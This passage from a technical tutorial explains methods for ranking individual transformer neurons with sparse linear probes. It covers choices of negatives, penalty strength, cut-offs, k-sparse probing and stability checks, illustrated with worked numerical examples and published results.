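Standardising doesn't help if an outlier dimension differs between the labels for an irrelevant reason. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) and *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) link outlier dimensions to word frequency. "Was", "had" and "said" are very common, so a past-tense sample full of them could push an outlier up the ranking because of frequency. The researcher can prevent this by matching the two classes on word frequency.

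She can also refit the probe with the outliers clipped and see whether the ranking changes. *Latent Performance Profiling* runs a similar check on two other statistics by clipping the five highest-variance dimensions to within three standard deviations of their means. She can also safely leave the outliers out of the probe's input, but disabling them inside the model is harmful. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that changing less than 0.0001% of the parameters, all in a few outlier dimensions, seriously disrupted performance.

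The problem is smaller but still present in feedforward neurons. *Less is MoE* (2026) found extreme activations among the feedforward neurons of one Qwen model, but relative to typical values, they were two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the extremes known from hidden states.

### One layer or all layers

Gurnee and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each layer, and Antverg and Belinkov did the same for layers 2, 7 and 12. This gives each probe fewer inputs, but the weights from separate probes have no common scale, so a researcher can't use them to tell whether the top neuron in layer 3 matters more than the top neuron in layer 9. She may also miss a property that the model builds up over several layers.

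The choice of layer affects some ranking methods more than others. Fan and colleagues measured how much each method's top neurons overlapped with a ranking pooled from several methods. For BERT, the elastic net's overlap fell from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12, while the mean difference method's overlap fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. They attribute the difficulty of the last layer to strong correlations among its neurons.

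Probing all layers together puts every neuron in one ranking but adds many more correlated inputs. For English, Li and Subramani's linear probes predicted inflection, which includes past tense, with roughly 0.9 to 1.0 accuracy in every layer. A probe on all layers therefore receives the past-tense signal dozens of times. Hidden states are especially repetitive because each layer adds to the previous one and leaves much of it in place. Since L1 may select any one of several correlated neurons, the layer of a selected neuron is weak evidence about where the model computes tense.

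### Which number to give the probe

Differences in scale between neurons can affect a ranking based on raw activations, and standardising removes them. A researcher should calculate the means and standard deviations on the training examples only and apply them unchanged to the test examples. Standardising can greatly inflate the activations of neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron is 1 on a single example out of 400 and 0 on the rest, its standard deviation is about 0.05, so standardising turns that one activation into about 20. A probe can then use the neuron to memorise the example. Dropping neurons with very low variance prevents this but may remove a neuron for a rare property. Cavus and colleagues did not filter out low-variance neurons.

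Gao and colleagues instead used a neuron's contribution, the size of what it adds to its layer's output relative to the size of the whole output. A neuron with activation 0.5 whose column in W₂ has length 2 adds more than one with activation 0.8 and a column of length 1. This is a sensible measure of how much a neuron does in a given forward pass, but the column's length is the same for every example, so standardising the contributions cancels it. A standardised contribution then differs from a standardised activation only in being divided by the size of the layer's output and in losing the activation's sign.

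Words and answers usually span several tokens, so the researcher has to reduce each one to a single vector. If the model splits "jumped" into "jump" and "ed", Li and Subramani would take the vector at "ed", while Antverg and Belinkov would average the two. The last token usually has the most context, but here its spelling also reveals the label. A neuron that responds to "ed" would rank high and then fail on "ran". Averaging weakens this clue but doesn't remove it, so the researcher should report results for irregular verbs separately.

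Averaging over a longer text loses more detail. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe on averaged French text can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns. Outliers can also make averages misleading. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes extreme values that occur at one token position and barely change between inputs. If such a value is 1,000 and the dimension's other values are near zero, the average is about 100 for a ten-token sentence and about 50 for a twenty-token one. The average then tracks sentence length, so the dimension will rank high for any label that correlates with length. Leaving that token out of the average solves this.

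For question answering, Gao and colleagues used only the answer tokens, while Cavus and colleagues calculated separate contributions for answer and non-answer tokens.

### What to compare past-tense verbs with

The choice of negative examples strongly affects what a ranking means. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians, which may select neurons that respond to people in general if the negatives are random words, or to anything political if the negatives are names of other people.

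The same thing can happen with tense. Imagine three neurons that output either 1 (firing) or 0. The verb neuron fires on every verb. The tense neuron fires on 80% of past-tense verbs and nothing else. The "was" neuron fires only on the word "was", which makes up 30% of the past-tense examples. One in ten of the random negatives is a verb in another form. The table gives each neuron's mean difference.

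| Data set | Verb neuron | Tense neuron | "Was" neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense verbs against random other words | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Past-tense verbs against other verb forms | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| As above, with each word at most 3 times in 200 past-tense examples | 0 | 0.80 | 0.015 |

In the first data set, the verb neuron ranks first although it carries no information about a verb's tense. With classes of equal size, predicting "past tense" whenever this neuron fires would be right 95% of the time, so accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. Using only verbs as negatives fixes the ranking, and the cap on repeated words removes most of the effect of "was".

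Fan and colleagues drew their negatives at random from all words without the tag in question. For their past-tense verb tag, this set-up resembles the first row. It is reasonable for finding what distinguishes past-tense verbs from words in general, but poor for isolating tense. For verb tense, Gurnee and colleagues used only other verbs as negatives. They also limited each name to three occurrences in their data on people.

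Even when all the negatives are verbs, spelling is still a clue, since many past-tense forms end in "ed" and present-tense forms don't. Including past participles among the negatives makes spelling less useful, because "walked" in "has walked" is spelled like the past tense but has a different grammatical role. This requires labels that separate the two forms. The part-of-speech tags that Fan and colleagues used do so, but Universal Dependencies, a common standard for grammatical annotation, marks both as past.

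Rare negatives are easy to overlook. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to distinguish the titles of scientific papers from random tokens almost perfectly, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the negatives to affect the score.

Class balance has a smaller effect. With 400 examples split equally, the standard error of a mean difference is 0.1 standard deviations. With 80 positives and 320 negatives, it rises to 0.125, so the ranking gets noisier. Accuracy also becomes misleading, because a probe that always predicts "not past tense" is right 80% of the time.

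### Keeping the same words out of training and test

A probe can also memorise individual words. With 768 inputs and an offset, a linear probe can fit any labels on almost any set of up to 769 points. If every verb form had one fixed vector, the probe could memorise hundreds of forms. Context makes the vectors vary, but Li and Subramani's linear probes still identified a word's dictionary form in early layers with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0.

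Antverg and Belinkov dropped any label with fewer than 100 different words in any part of the data. This makes memorising harder but doesn't rule it out, because 100 is still well below 769. A stricter remedy is to keep all forms of a verb on the same side of the split, so that if "walked" is in the training data, "walk" and "walks" can't be in the test data. The split also affects the ranking when the researcher uses held-out examples to choose the penalty strength. If those examples repeat the training words, the researcher is likely to choose a weak penalty, which lets the probe keep neurons for individual words. Fan and colleagues divided their examples 70/15/15 between training, development and test, and the main text of their paper describes no separation by word.

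Selecting whole questions raises the same issue. Cavus and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and kept only questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. This gives clean labels, but it also puts each question in just one class. A neuron that responds to obscure subjects could therefore separate the classes without detecting whether an answer is false. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would control for this, but the filter removes every question that has both.

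### How many examples for how many neurons

Fan and colleagues and Cavus and colleagues made opposite choices on most of these points.

| | BERT study | Gemma study |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 768 hidden-state dimensions, one layer at a time | 10,240 feedforward neurons in each of 34 layers, all together |
| Input | activations for one word | contributions for answer and non-answer tokens |
| Positive examples | words with a given tag | questions answered wrongly ten times out of ten |
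| Number of examples | at least 200 per tag, plus as many negatives | at most 2,000 questions per data set |

With 200 positives and 200 negatives, the BERT study trains on 280 of the 400 examples and has 768 neurons, or 2.7 neurons per training example. The Gemma study has at least 174 neurons per question, and more after the filter. In both cases, an unpenalised probe could usually fit the training labels perfectly even if they were random.

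The second ratio overstates the risk that a neuron ranks first by pure luck. Among d independent neurons with no connection to the label, the largest correlation with it over n examples is roughly √(2 ln d / n). That gives 0.22 for the smallest BERT data set and 0.11 for 348,160 neurons with 2,000 questions. If the filter left only 500 questions, the second figure would rise to 0.23. This correlation depends far more on the number of examples than on the number of neurons, which enters only through its logarithm.

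## Setting the penalty strength and turning weights into a ranked list

A researcher with more neurons than training examples needs a penalty and has to choose its strength. The usual method is to fit the probe at many strengths and compare accuracy on held-out examples. This rules out penalties that are far too strong, but a wide range of strengths give about the same accuracy, and the ranking of neurons can change within that range.

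### What accuracy can decide

Dalvi and colleagues fitted elastic-net probes for English part-of-speech tagging with 81 combinations of penalty strengths, using nine values of λ₁ (for L1) and nine of λ₂ (for L2). The table gives the accuracy in per cent for L1 alone, L2 alone, and both at the same strength.

| Strength | L1 alone | L2 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.01 | 94.01 | 94.01 |
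| 10⁻⁶ | 93.95 | 94.01 | 93.95 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 93.41 | 94.01 | 93.40 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 90.87 | 93.99 | 90.85 |
| 10⁻³ | 82.80 | 93.71 | 82.71 |
| 10⁻² | 47.73 | 91.28 | 46.06 |
| 10⁻¹ | 14.30 | 80.51 | 14.30 |
| 1 | 14.30 | 14.30 | 14.30 |

At equal strength, L1 lowers accuracy much more than L2 because most weights are far below 1, and squaring them makes the L2 penalty smaller. The 14.30% at the bottom is probably the accuracy of a probe that gives every word the same tag.

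Dalvi and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 10⁻⁵ and kept these values for all their experiments, including those on other languages, properties and models. Many other choices would have been just as easy to defend. Of the 81 combinations, 24 come within one point of the unpenalised probe, including every combination with λ₁ up to 10⁻⁵ and λ₂ up to 10⁻³.

Even one point may be too generous. A baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag, without using the network's activations, reached 91.6% on the test data. The unpenalised probe is only 2.4 points better, so the 0.6 points lost at the chosen setting are about a quarter of its advantage. (The two figures may come from different held-out sentences.)

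Accuracy is a poor guide to the ranking because it depends only on which label gets the highest score. Halving all the weights and the offset changes no predictions, and shifting weight between neurons that carry the same signal changes very few, even though it can reorder the neurons.

A large change in ranking can come with only a small change in accuracy. In the earlier example with five copies of x and one neuron z, suppose x and z are normally distributed and the probe predicts whether x + 0.3z is positive. With the L2 weights from that example, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers accuracy from 97.3% to 96.8% but moves z from first to last among the six neurons. The grid for English tags contains only accuracies, so we can't tell from it how much the rankings of real neurons differed between its cells.

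### An automatic search

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, describe choosing the strengths by hand as cumbersome and error-prone. They replaced it with a score. For each pair of strengths, they trained a probe on all the neurons, ranked the neurons by weight, and calculated

S = α(A_top − A_bottom) − β(A_unpenalised − A_penalised).

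A_top is the trained probe's accuracy when all neurons outside the top 20% are masked (set to zero) without retraining. A_bottom is the same for the bottom 20%. The second bracket is the accuracy lost to the penalty when the probe has all its inputs. Durrani and colleagues set α and β to 0.5 and chose the pair with the highest S. They call the 20% arbitrary, but fixing it in advance meant much less computation, since they didn't have to repeat the search for every possible size of set.

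The next table applies the formula to two invented settings, with accuracies in per cent.

| | Weak penalty (invented) | Strong penalty (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A_top | 80 | 84 |
| A_bottom | 40 | 20 |
| A_unpenalised | 96 | 96 |
| A_penalised | 95.5 | 86 |
| S | 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 19.75 | 0.5 × 64 − 0.5 × 10 = 27 |

The strong penalty scores higher even though it lowers accuracy by ten points. When α equals β, a point of difference between top and bottom counts as much as a point of accuracy, and that difference can vary by tens of points. If α stays at 0.5, the weak penalty scores higher only when β exceeds about 1.26.

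A more serious problem is that the first bracket measures how concentrated the probe's weights are, which depends partly on the penalty. Suppose L1 sets the weights of the bottom 20% of neurons to zero. Masking the other neurons then leaves only the probe's offset, so A_bottom falls to the accuracy of a constant guess, even if the bottom 20% contain a complete copy of the signal.

BERT's low-ranked neurons seem to hold nearly all the information needed to predict part-of-speech tags, but the original probe gave them too little weight to use it. In the masking test, the bottom 20% of neurons gave an accuracy of 16.86%. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi, 2021) reports 94.9% for the bottom 5% and 96.0% for the top 5%, evidently from probes retrained on those neurons alone.

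S is therefore computed with the same probe that produced the ranking, a weakness that Antverg and Belinkov criticise in this literature generally. S can also be high even if a second sample of sentences would put different neurons in the top 20%, or if the model does not use the top-ranked neurons.

The search also gave very different penalties for different tasks. For part-of-speech tags in BERT, they were λ₁ = 10⁻³ and λ₂ = 10⁻², while for CCG tags, which describe a word's grammatical role in much more detail, they were λ₁ = 10⁻⁵ and λ₂ = 10⁻⁶. Tuning each task separately is reasonable for prediction, but a difference between two tasks' rankings may then come from the penalties.

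### Why published strengths are hard to compare

One paper may report λ = 10⁻⁵, another λ = 0.01, and a third C = 1.0, the default in scikit-learn, a widely used software library. Readers can tell almost nothing from these numbers about which penalty was strongest, because the numbers multiply different quantities.

Software that uses C usually minimises C times the summed loss plus the penalty. Dividing this by Cn, where n is the number of examples, gives an equivalent problem:

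average loss + (1/(Cn)) Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

A larger C therefore means a weaker penalty, and so does a larger dataset at the same C. On an averaged loss, C = 1.0 corresponds to λ = 0.001 with 1,000 examples and λ = 10⁻⁵ with 100,000. For L2, many programs also put a factor of ½ in front of the sum of squares, so the equivalent λ is 1/(2Cn).

A paper's formula doesn't always show whether its software summed or averaged the loss. Dalvi and colleagues print a summed loss, but their grid results fit an averaged one much better. At λ₁ = 0.1, accuracy fell to 14.30%, presumably because the penalty drove almost every weight to zero. L1 keeps a neuron's weight at zero only if the slope of the loss there is at most λ. With a summed loss, this slope is the total of contributions from every word in 20,000 training sentences, so it should be in the thousands for an informative neuron. A penalty of 0.1 could hardly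 keep such a neuron's weight at zero, so the software must have averaged the loss in some way, perhaps within each training batch.

Durrani and colleagues give the same formula and trained in batches of 512. The strength of the penalty at their λ differs by a factor of 512 depending on whether the software summed or averaged the loss within a batch. It also depends on the scale of the activations, as the earlier example with the rescaled z neuron showed.

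For L1 there is a natural unit that avoids most of these problems, which is the smallest penalty that sets every weight to zero. Call it λ_max. When all the weights are zero, the best a two-label probe can do is to predict the overall frequency p of the property for every example. On an averaged loss, the size of neuron j's slope is then

p(1 − p) × |mean activation with the property − mean activation without it|.

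λ_max is the largest of these values. With classes of equal size and a largest mean difference of 1.2, it is 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, and a λ of 0.03 is a tenth of it. That fraction stays the same whether the software sums or averages the loss, and whether it uses λ or C. Reporting it beside the number of non-zero weights would make two L1 studies much easier to compare.

### The order in which neurons enter

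As λ falls from λ_max, neurons acquire non-zero weights at different points. The weights at each λ make up the regularisation path. The formula for λ_max shows that the first neuron to enter is the one whose mean activation differs most between the labels, so an L1 probe with a strong enough penalty picks the same first neuron as a mean-difference ranking of the same activations. Each later neuron enters because its activations correlate with the errors that the earlier ones leave.

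A small example with squared loss shows what this does to a ranking. Let a, b, d and e be independent signals with variance 1, and let the target be a + b + 0.3d. Neurons A, B and D equal a, b and d. Neuron M is (a + b + e)/√3, a noisy mixture of the two main signals, which also has variance 1. The correlation with the target is 0.80 for M, 0.69 for A and B, and 0.21 for D.

| λ | M | A and B, each | D | Ranking by weight |
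|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.155 | 0 | 0 | M |
| 0.7 | 0.325 | 0.112 | 0 | M, then A and B |
| 0.5 | 0.232 | 0.366 | 0 | A and B, then M |
| 0.2 | 0.093 | 0.746 | 0.100 | A and B, then D, then M |
| 0.05 | 0.023 | 0.937 | 0.250 | A and B, then D, then M |

M enters at λ = 1.155, A and B at 0.789, and D at 0.3. M enters first because it is the best single predictor. But A and B together carry the same signals without the noise, so M's weight rises at first and then shrinks towards zero once they enter. M therefore ranks first by order of entry but last by weight at λ = 0.05.

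Both orders are useful, because M is the best single neuron to examine and A and B are the best pair. No single list gives the best set at both sizes. A researcher who publishes the ranking at only one λ has in effect chosen between them, so it is worth publishing the path, or at least the rankings at several strengths. An L2 probe has no order of entry, because all its weights are non-zero at every λ, but its ranking can also change with λ.

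### Ranking neurons for several labels

Sorting neurons by absolute weight is enough for a property with two labels, but part-of-speech tagging has dozens of labels, and each neuron has a weight for each.

A neuron's weight for a single label is harder to interpret than it looks. The probe calculates a score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so only differences between scores matter. Adding the same number to a neuron's weights for all labels therefore leaves every prediction unchanged, and the penalty determines which of these equivalent sets of weights the probe learns. L2 produces the set with a mean of zero across labels, while L1 produces one with a median of zero.

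A probe for nouns, verbs and adjectives might use a neuron that fires only on nouns. Ignoring shrinkage, L1 could give this neuron weights of 1, 0 and 0, while L2 would give it 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33 for the same predictions. Its score in the verb ranking is then 0 under L1 and 0.33 under L2. Under L2, it might therefore appear to be a verb neuron only because it helps the probe rule out nouns.

To get one ranking for all the labels, Dalvi and colleagues used an algorithm based on shares of weight:

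1. For each label, sort the neurons by absolute weight and take them from the top until they hold p per cent of that label's total. Start with a very small p.
2. Pool the neurons from all the labels and add any new ones to the end of the ranking.
3. Raise p by a small step and repeat until it reaches 100.

The algorithm does not define an order among neurons that join at the same step, so large steps make the ranking coarse.

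Antverg and Belinkov object that the algorithm gives each label the same number of places in the ranking, however many neurons matter for it. In their example, ten neurons are important for label A and two for label B. The first ten places go to five neurons for A and five for B, so three unimportant neurons chosen for B rank above five that are important for A.

As printed, though, the algorithm takes an equal share of each label's weight, which may mean different numbers of neurons for different labels. If A's ten important neurons each hold 9% of its weight and B's two each hold 45%, the ranking at p = 90 contains exactly those twelve neurons. The objection becomes serious when a label's weight is thinly spread. If B's two important neurons instead hold 20% each and the other 766 neurons in the layer share the remaining 60% equally, then by p = 45 the algorithm has taken five neurons for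 A and 66 for B, 64 of which are unimportant for B. A weak penalty makes this more likely because it leaves many small weights in place.

Antverg and Belinkov rank neurons by their mean absolute weight across all labels. They report that this did better in early experiments and suits large sets of labels. It avoids the problem because a small weight stays small whatever its label.

But averaging can give a low rank to a neuron that has a large weight for only one label. With 44 labels, a neuron with a weight of 4.4 for one label and zero for the rest has an average absolute weight of 0.1. A neuron with weights of +0.2 for half the labels and −0.2 for the other half has an average of 0.2 and ranks higher. Averaging suits a researcher who wants a small set of neurons for tagging in general. To study one tag, such as past-tense verbs, it is better to rank neurons by their weights for that tag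 or to train a two-label probe.

### Where to cut the list

The simplest cut-off is to keep every neuron with a non-zero weight. The number of neurons kept then depends on λ. In the example with neuron M, it is one at λ = 1.0, three at λ = 0.5 and four at λ = 0.2. This cut-off also needs fitting software that produces exact zeros. Ordinary gradient descent usually leaves small non-zero weights where the true L1 solution is zero, so the researcher has to add a threshold, which also affects how many neurons are kept.

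For each label, Dalvi and colleagues kept the highest-weighted neurons that together held 25% of the total weight. They used the number of neurons kept to compare how widely the network spreads different properties. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen neurons each. The end-of-sentence marker and question adverbs such as "where" needed fewer than ten, and months of the year needed only a couple. They concluded that the network spreads information about open classes of words, which can always gain new members, over more neurons than information about closed classes.

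This comparison is fairer than one between studies, because every label had the same penalty. But a fixed L1 penalty is effectively stronger for rare labels. In the formula for λ_max, the mean difference is multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for a tag on 20% of words and about 0.002 for a tag on 0.2%. At the same λ, the first neuron to enter the probe must have a mean difference about 80 times as large for the rare tag as for the common one. Months are rare in most text, so the penalty may explain part of their short list. It can't explain the whole pattern, because the end-of-sentence tag also had a short list, and every sentence has an end marker.

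Durrani and colleagues tied the cut-off to accuracy instead. They trained a probe on all neurons from all layers, ranked the neurons, and trained new probes on the top 1%, 2% and so on. They stopped when accuracy came within a chosen margin δ of the full probe's. For BERT, which has 9,984 neurons including its embedding layer, this gave the following sets, with test accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Tags | Accuracy, all neurons | Set at δ = 0.5 | Accuracy | Set at δ = 2 | Accuracy |
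|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 44 | 96.04 | 400 | 95.86 | 250 | 93.70 |
| Word meaning | 73 | 92.09 | 400 | 92.12 | 250 | 91.44 |
| Phrase boundaries | 22 | 95.01 | 1,000 | 94.99 | 600 | 93.53 |
| CCG grammatical role | 1,272 | 92.16 | 1,500 | 92.36 | 698 | 91.73 |

The two tasks about sentence structure needed more neurons than the two about individual words. The number of tags alone doesn't explain this, since the phrase-boundary task has the fewest tags and needed 1,000 neurons at the stricter margin. In T-ELMo, an older transformer, the CCG task needed a third of all the neurons at δ = 0.5 and a tenth at δ = 2.

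The exact set sizes are less reliable than the general pattern. On the test data, the 250 neurons for parts of speech fall 2.34 points short of the full probe, outside the margin of 2. The 698 neurons for the CCG task fall 0.43 points short, which would satisfy the stricter margin of half a point with fewer than half as many neurons as the published 1,500. For word meaning in XLNet, another transformer, the published sets have 400 neurons at both margins, but one reaches 92.62% and the other 90.92%. Half a point is a very small margin compared with this 1.7-point difference between sets of the same size.

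A minimal set in this sense is the shortest top section of one particular ranking that meets the accuracy threshold. Another set of neurons might meet it with fewer, and more than one set can work. The lowest-ranked 5% of BERT's neurons, about 500, reached 94.9% on parts of speech after retraining, so they would also pass at δ = 2. "BERT needs 250 neurons for parts of speech" therefore means that 250 neurons are enough for a probe.

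### Fixing the number of neurons

A researcher can limit the number of neurons directly instead of choosing a penalty and counting the neurons that keep non-zero weights. Gurnee and colleagues call this k-sparse probing, where k is the maximum number of neurons with non-zero weights. They fit probes for several values of k and compare the results. Unlike λ, k means the same thing regardless of the software, the number of examples or the scale of the activations.

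Since an exact search is impractical for a large layer, Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways to choose the k neurons:

- The mean difference, the F-statistic and mutual information score each neuron separately. The F-statistic compares the difference between the labels with the variation within them. Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label.
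- The L1 method fits one probe to all the neurons in a layer and takes the k largest absolute weights.
- Adaptive thresholding fits an elastic-net probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, fits again on those, and continues until k are left.
- Optimal sparse probing fits a linear classifier with a hard limit of k non-zero weights and proves that no other choice gives a lower training loss. This is practical only for small k.

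Whichever method they used to select neurons, they then trained a new logistic probe on those neurons alone. Its predictions use its own weights rather than those used for selection, so strong shrinkage in the first fit doesn't carry over into the second.

To save time, Gurnee and colleagues discarded neurons with small mean differences before running either optimal sparse probing or adaptive thresholding. The proof of optimality therefore applies only to the neurons that passed this filter. A neuron that only cancels another neuron's noise has a mean difference of about zero, so the filter would remove it even if it belonged to the best pair. The filter is still suitable when the goal is to find neurons that carry the property.

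The next table compares five of the methods by F1 score, averaged over models and properties, using the best layer for each combination. F1 combines the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive examples it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
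| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The L1 ranking is the worst of the four real methods for a single neuron and the best for eight. The example with neuron M suggests why. A probe fitted to all neurons can give the best single predictor a small weight because other neurons predict better together. The mean difference can instead select neurons that carry redundant information. Still, the selection methods differ by at most 0.02, and the mean difference takes a fraction of a second to compute. Gurnee and colleagues recommend it when speed matters, adaptive thresholding for trying many values of k, and optimal sparse probing when a formal guarantee justifies the longer running time.

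L1 can have a small lead over optimal sparse probing at k = 8 because optimal sparse probing minimises a different loss on the training data, after the filter, while the table gives F1 on new data.

### How many neurons different properties need

Gurnee and colleagues used adaptive thresholding to reduce k from 256 to 1 for over 100 properties in seven models. Some properties needed only one neuron. The researchers found individual neurons that were active almost only in French text, and others almost only in Go code. They suggest that these properties, which apply to a whole passage, are useful enough to a model for each to have a dedicated neuron.

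In the compound-word test described earlier, one neuron also seemed to be enough, because many individual neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from the negative examples. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons were active for many unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because few other phrases activated all three. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using each neuron for several. The case also shows that the k a property seems to need depends on the negative examples.

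A dataset of true and false factual statements was at the other extreme. The researchers had hoped to find a neuron for falsehood, but probes with few neurons did poorly. Accuracy kept rising until the probes used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. The researchers suspect that even this probe detected the model's reaction to an unexpected ending rather than falsehood itself. They also found no small set of neurons for particular prefixes and suffixes, although a probe on all the neurons predicted them fairly well.

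Probes needed fewer neurons on average in larger models. Programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew, while parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some very simple features of the text were most concentrated in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model may replace one neuron for words in capital letters with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capital letters would then need several neurons because the model had become more specialised.

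A large k is therefore hard to interpret by itself. The neurons could jointly represent one feature in superposition, or each could represent a simpler feature that the label combines with the others. In Gurnee and colleagues' illustration, a probe for living female footballers might need three neurons, one for being alive, one for being female and one for playing football. If the label is a union of separate groups, such as athletes from different sports, the activations can distinguish the two explanations, because if each neuron represents one sport, only one should be active for each athlete. This check doesn't work for the footballers, since all three neurons should be active at once.

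A small k can also mislead, since adding a neuron that repeats one already in a k-sparse probe does not improve the probe. Gurnee and colleagues note that finding all the important neurons requires iterative pruning, or repeatedly removing the neurons found so far and searching again. In the example with five copies of x, a search with k = 1 would need five rounds to find them all.

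## Checking whether other fits and other methods select the same neurons

A published ranking usually comes from a single fit, with one sample of sentences, one penalty and one method. Researchers can test whether the ranking is repeatable by changing one of these at a time and counting how many of the top neurons are selected again.

### Measuring overlap

The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose one fit selects neurons 3, 17, 42, 101 and 250, and another selects 17, 42, 88, 250 and 611. The sets share three of seven distinct neurons, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43. Some papers instead report the fraction of one set that also appears in the other, which is 3/5, or 60%, here.

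Even random lists overlap a little. If two lists each have 100 of a layer's 768 neurons, every neuron on the first has a 100/768 chance of being on the second, so the lists share about 13 neurons on average. Antverg and Belinkov calculate an expected overlap of 13.02 neurons for two random lists and 1.69 for three. Thirteen shared neurons give a Jaccard similarity of 0.07, and two random lists of this length rarely share more than 20. The expected number grows with the square of the list length, so two random lists that each contain half of the layer will share about half of their neurons.

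The lists should also have the same length. If one penalty leaves 10 non-zero weights and another leaves 40, the Jaccard similarity can't exceed 0.25, even if the longer list contains every neuron in the shorter one. Comparing the top k neurons at a fixed k avoids this.

### Refitting the same probe

The most basic check keeps the method and changes the examples. A common way to do this is the bootstrap:

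1. Draw n examples at random from the n training examples, with replacement. Some examples will appear more than once, and about 37% won't appear at all.
2. Standardise the neurons again, refit the probe on this sample, and keep the top k neurons.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Average the Jaccard similarity over all pairs of selected sets, and record how often each neuron was among the top k.

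The researcher should sample related examples in whole groups, such as all the forms of one verb or all the answers to one question. Otherwise most verbs appear in every sample, and a neuron that responds to a few particular verbs can look stable.

If choosing λ is part of the procedure, she should choose it again for each bootstrap sample, using separate held-out data. Splitting the bootstrap sample itself would put copies of the same example in both the training and validation sets, which favours penalties that are too weak.

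Bootstrap results somewhat overstate how consistently the same neurons would be selected on new text, because any two samples share many examples. On average, 63% of the distinct examples in one sample are also in the other. Splitting the data into two separate halves is a stricter test, but it leaves each probe with only half the data. For the smallest tags in the BERT study described earlier, that would be 140 training examples for 768 neurons.

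To check the effect of the penalty strength λ, the researcher refits the probe on the same examples over a range of λ that includes every value with nearly the best held-out accuracy. If the top 50 neurons differ greatly among these values, the list from any one of them depends partly on the choice of λ.

### Stability selection

In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) turned repeated fitting into a selection method. They draw a random half of the examples without replacement, run an L1-penalised fit over a range of λ, and note which variables get non-zero weights at each λ. After about 100 subsamples, they keep every variable whose selection frequency reaches a cut-off π for at least one λ. They recommend a cut-off between 0.6 and 0.9 and report that the exact value matters little.

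The main attraction is a bound on the number of mistakes. Let d be the number of neurons, q the average number that a subsample selects over the whole range of λ, and V the number of irrelevant neurons in the final set. Under two assumptions discussed below,

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)d).

To derive the bound, we split the data at random into two halves and run the selection on each. Suppose an irrelevant neuron has a probability of q/d of being selected in one half. The halves have no examples in common, so the probability that both select it is (q/d)². If the neuron appears in at least a fraction π of the selected sets over many splits, both halves must have selected it in at least a fraction 2π − 1 of the splits. For example, appearing in 90% of the sets requires both halves to select it in at least 80% of the splits. The fraction of splits in which both halves select it can't be negative and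 averages (q/d)², so it reaches 2π − 1 with a probability of at most (q/d)²/(2π − 1). Adding this up over at most d irrelevant neurons gives the bound.

For a layer of 768 neurons, if the probe selects 20 in each subsample, the bound is 0.65 irrelevant neurons at a cut-off of 0.9 and 2.6 at a cut-off of 0.6. If it selects 100 in each subsample, the bound rises to 16 even at a cut-off of 0.9. To keep the bound below one at that cut-off, the penalty must be strong enough that the probe selects at most 24 neurons per subsample.

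Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium, with the activity of 4,088 genes as inputs and vitamin production as the target. They shuffled all but six of the genes across the samples, which destroyed any real connection between the shuffled genes and the target. An ordinary L1 fit with λ chosen by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled.

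A researcher could run the same test on neurons by shuffling the activations of all but a few. The test would be easier than the real problem, because shuffling also removes the correlations between the real signals and the irrelevant inputs, which cause much of the difficulty in a network.

Such correlations also undermine the bound, which assumes that the selection method does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable. The first assumption is harmless. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that the second means, in practice, that every irrelevant variable is equally likely to be selected. Correlations break this assumption, because an irrelevant neuron that correlates with a relevant one is much more likely to be selected than one that doesn't, and may be selected in nearly every subsample.

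Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by bounding a different quantity, the number of variables in the final set that have a low probability of selection in a single fit, whether or not those variables are relevant. They draw the subsamples in pairs of non-overlapping halves. In their example, a fit selects 50 of 1,000 variables and the cut-off is 0.6. The final set then contains, on average, at most a quarter as many variables with a below-average selection probability as a single fit on half the data does.

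This version suits neurons better because it covers only what refitting can establish. A neuron that cancels another neuron's noise will have a high selection probability in every sample, so it will pass, which is the right result if the question is whether the selection is repeatable.

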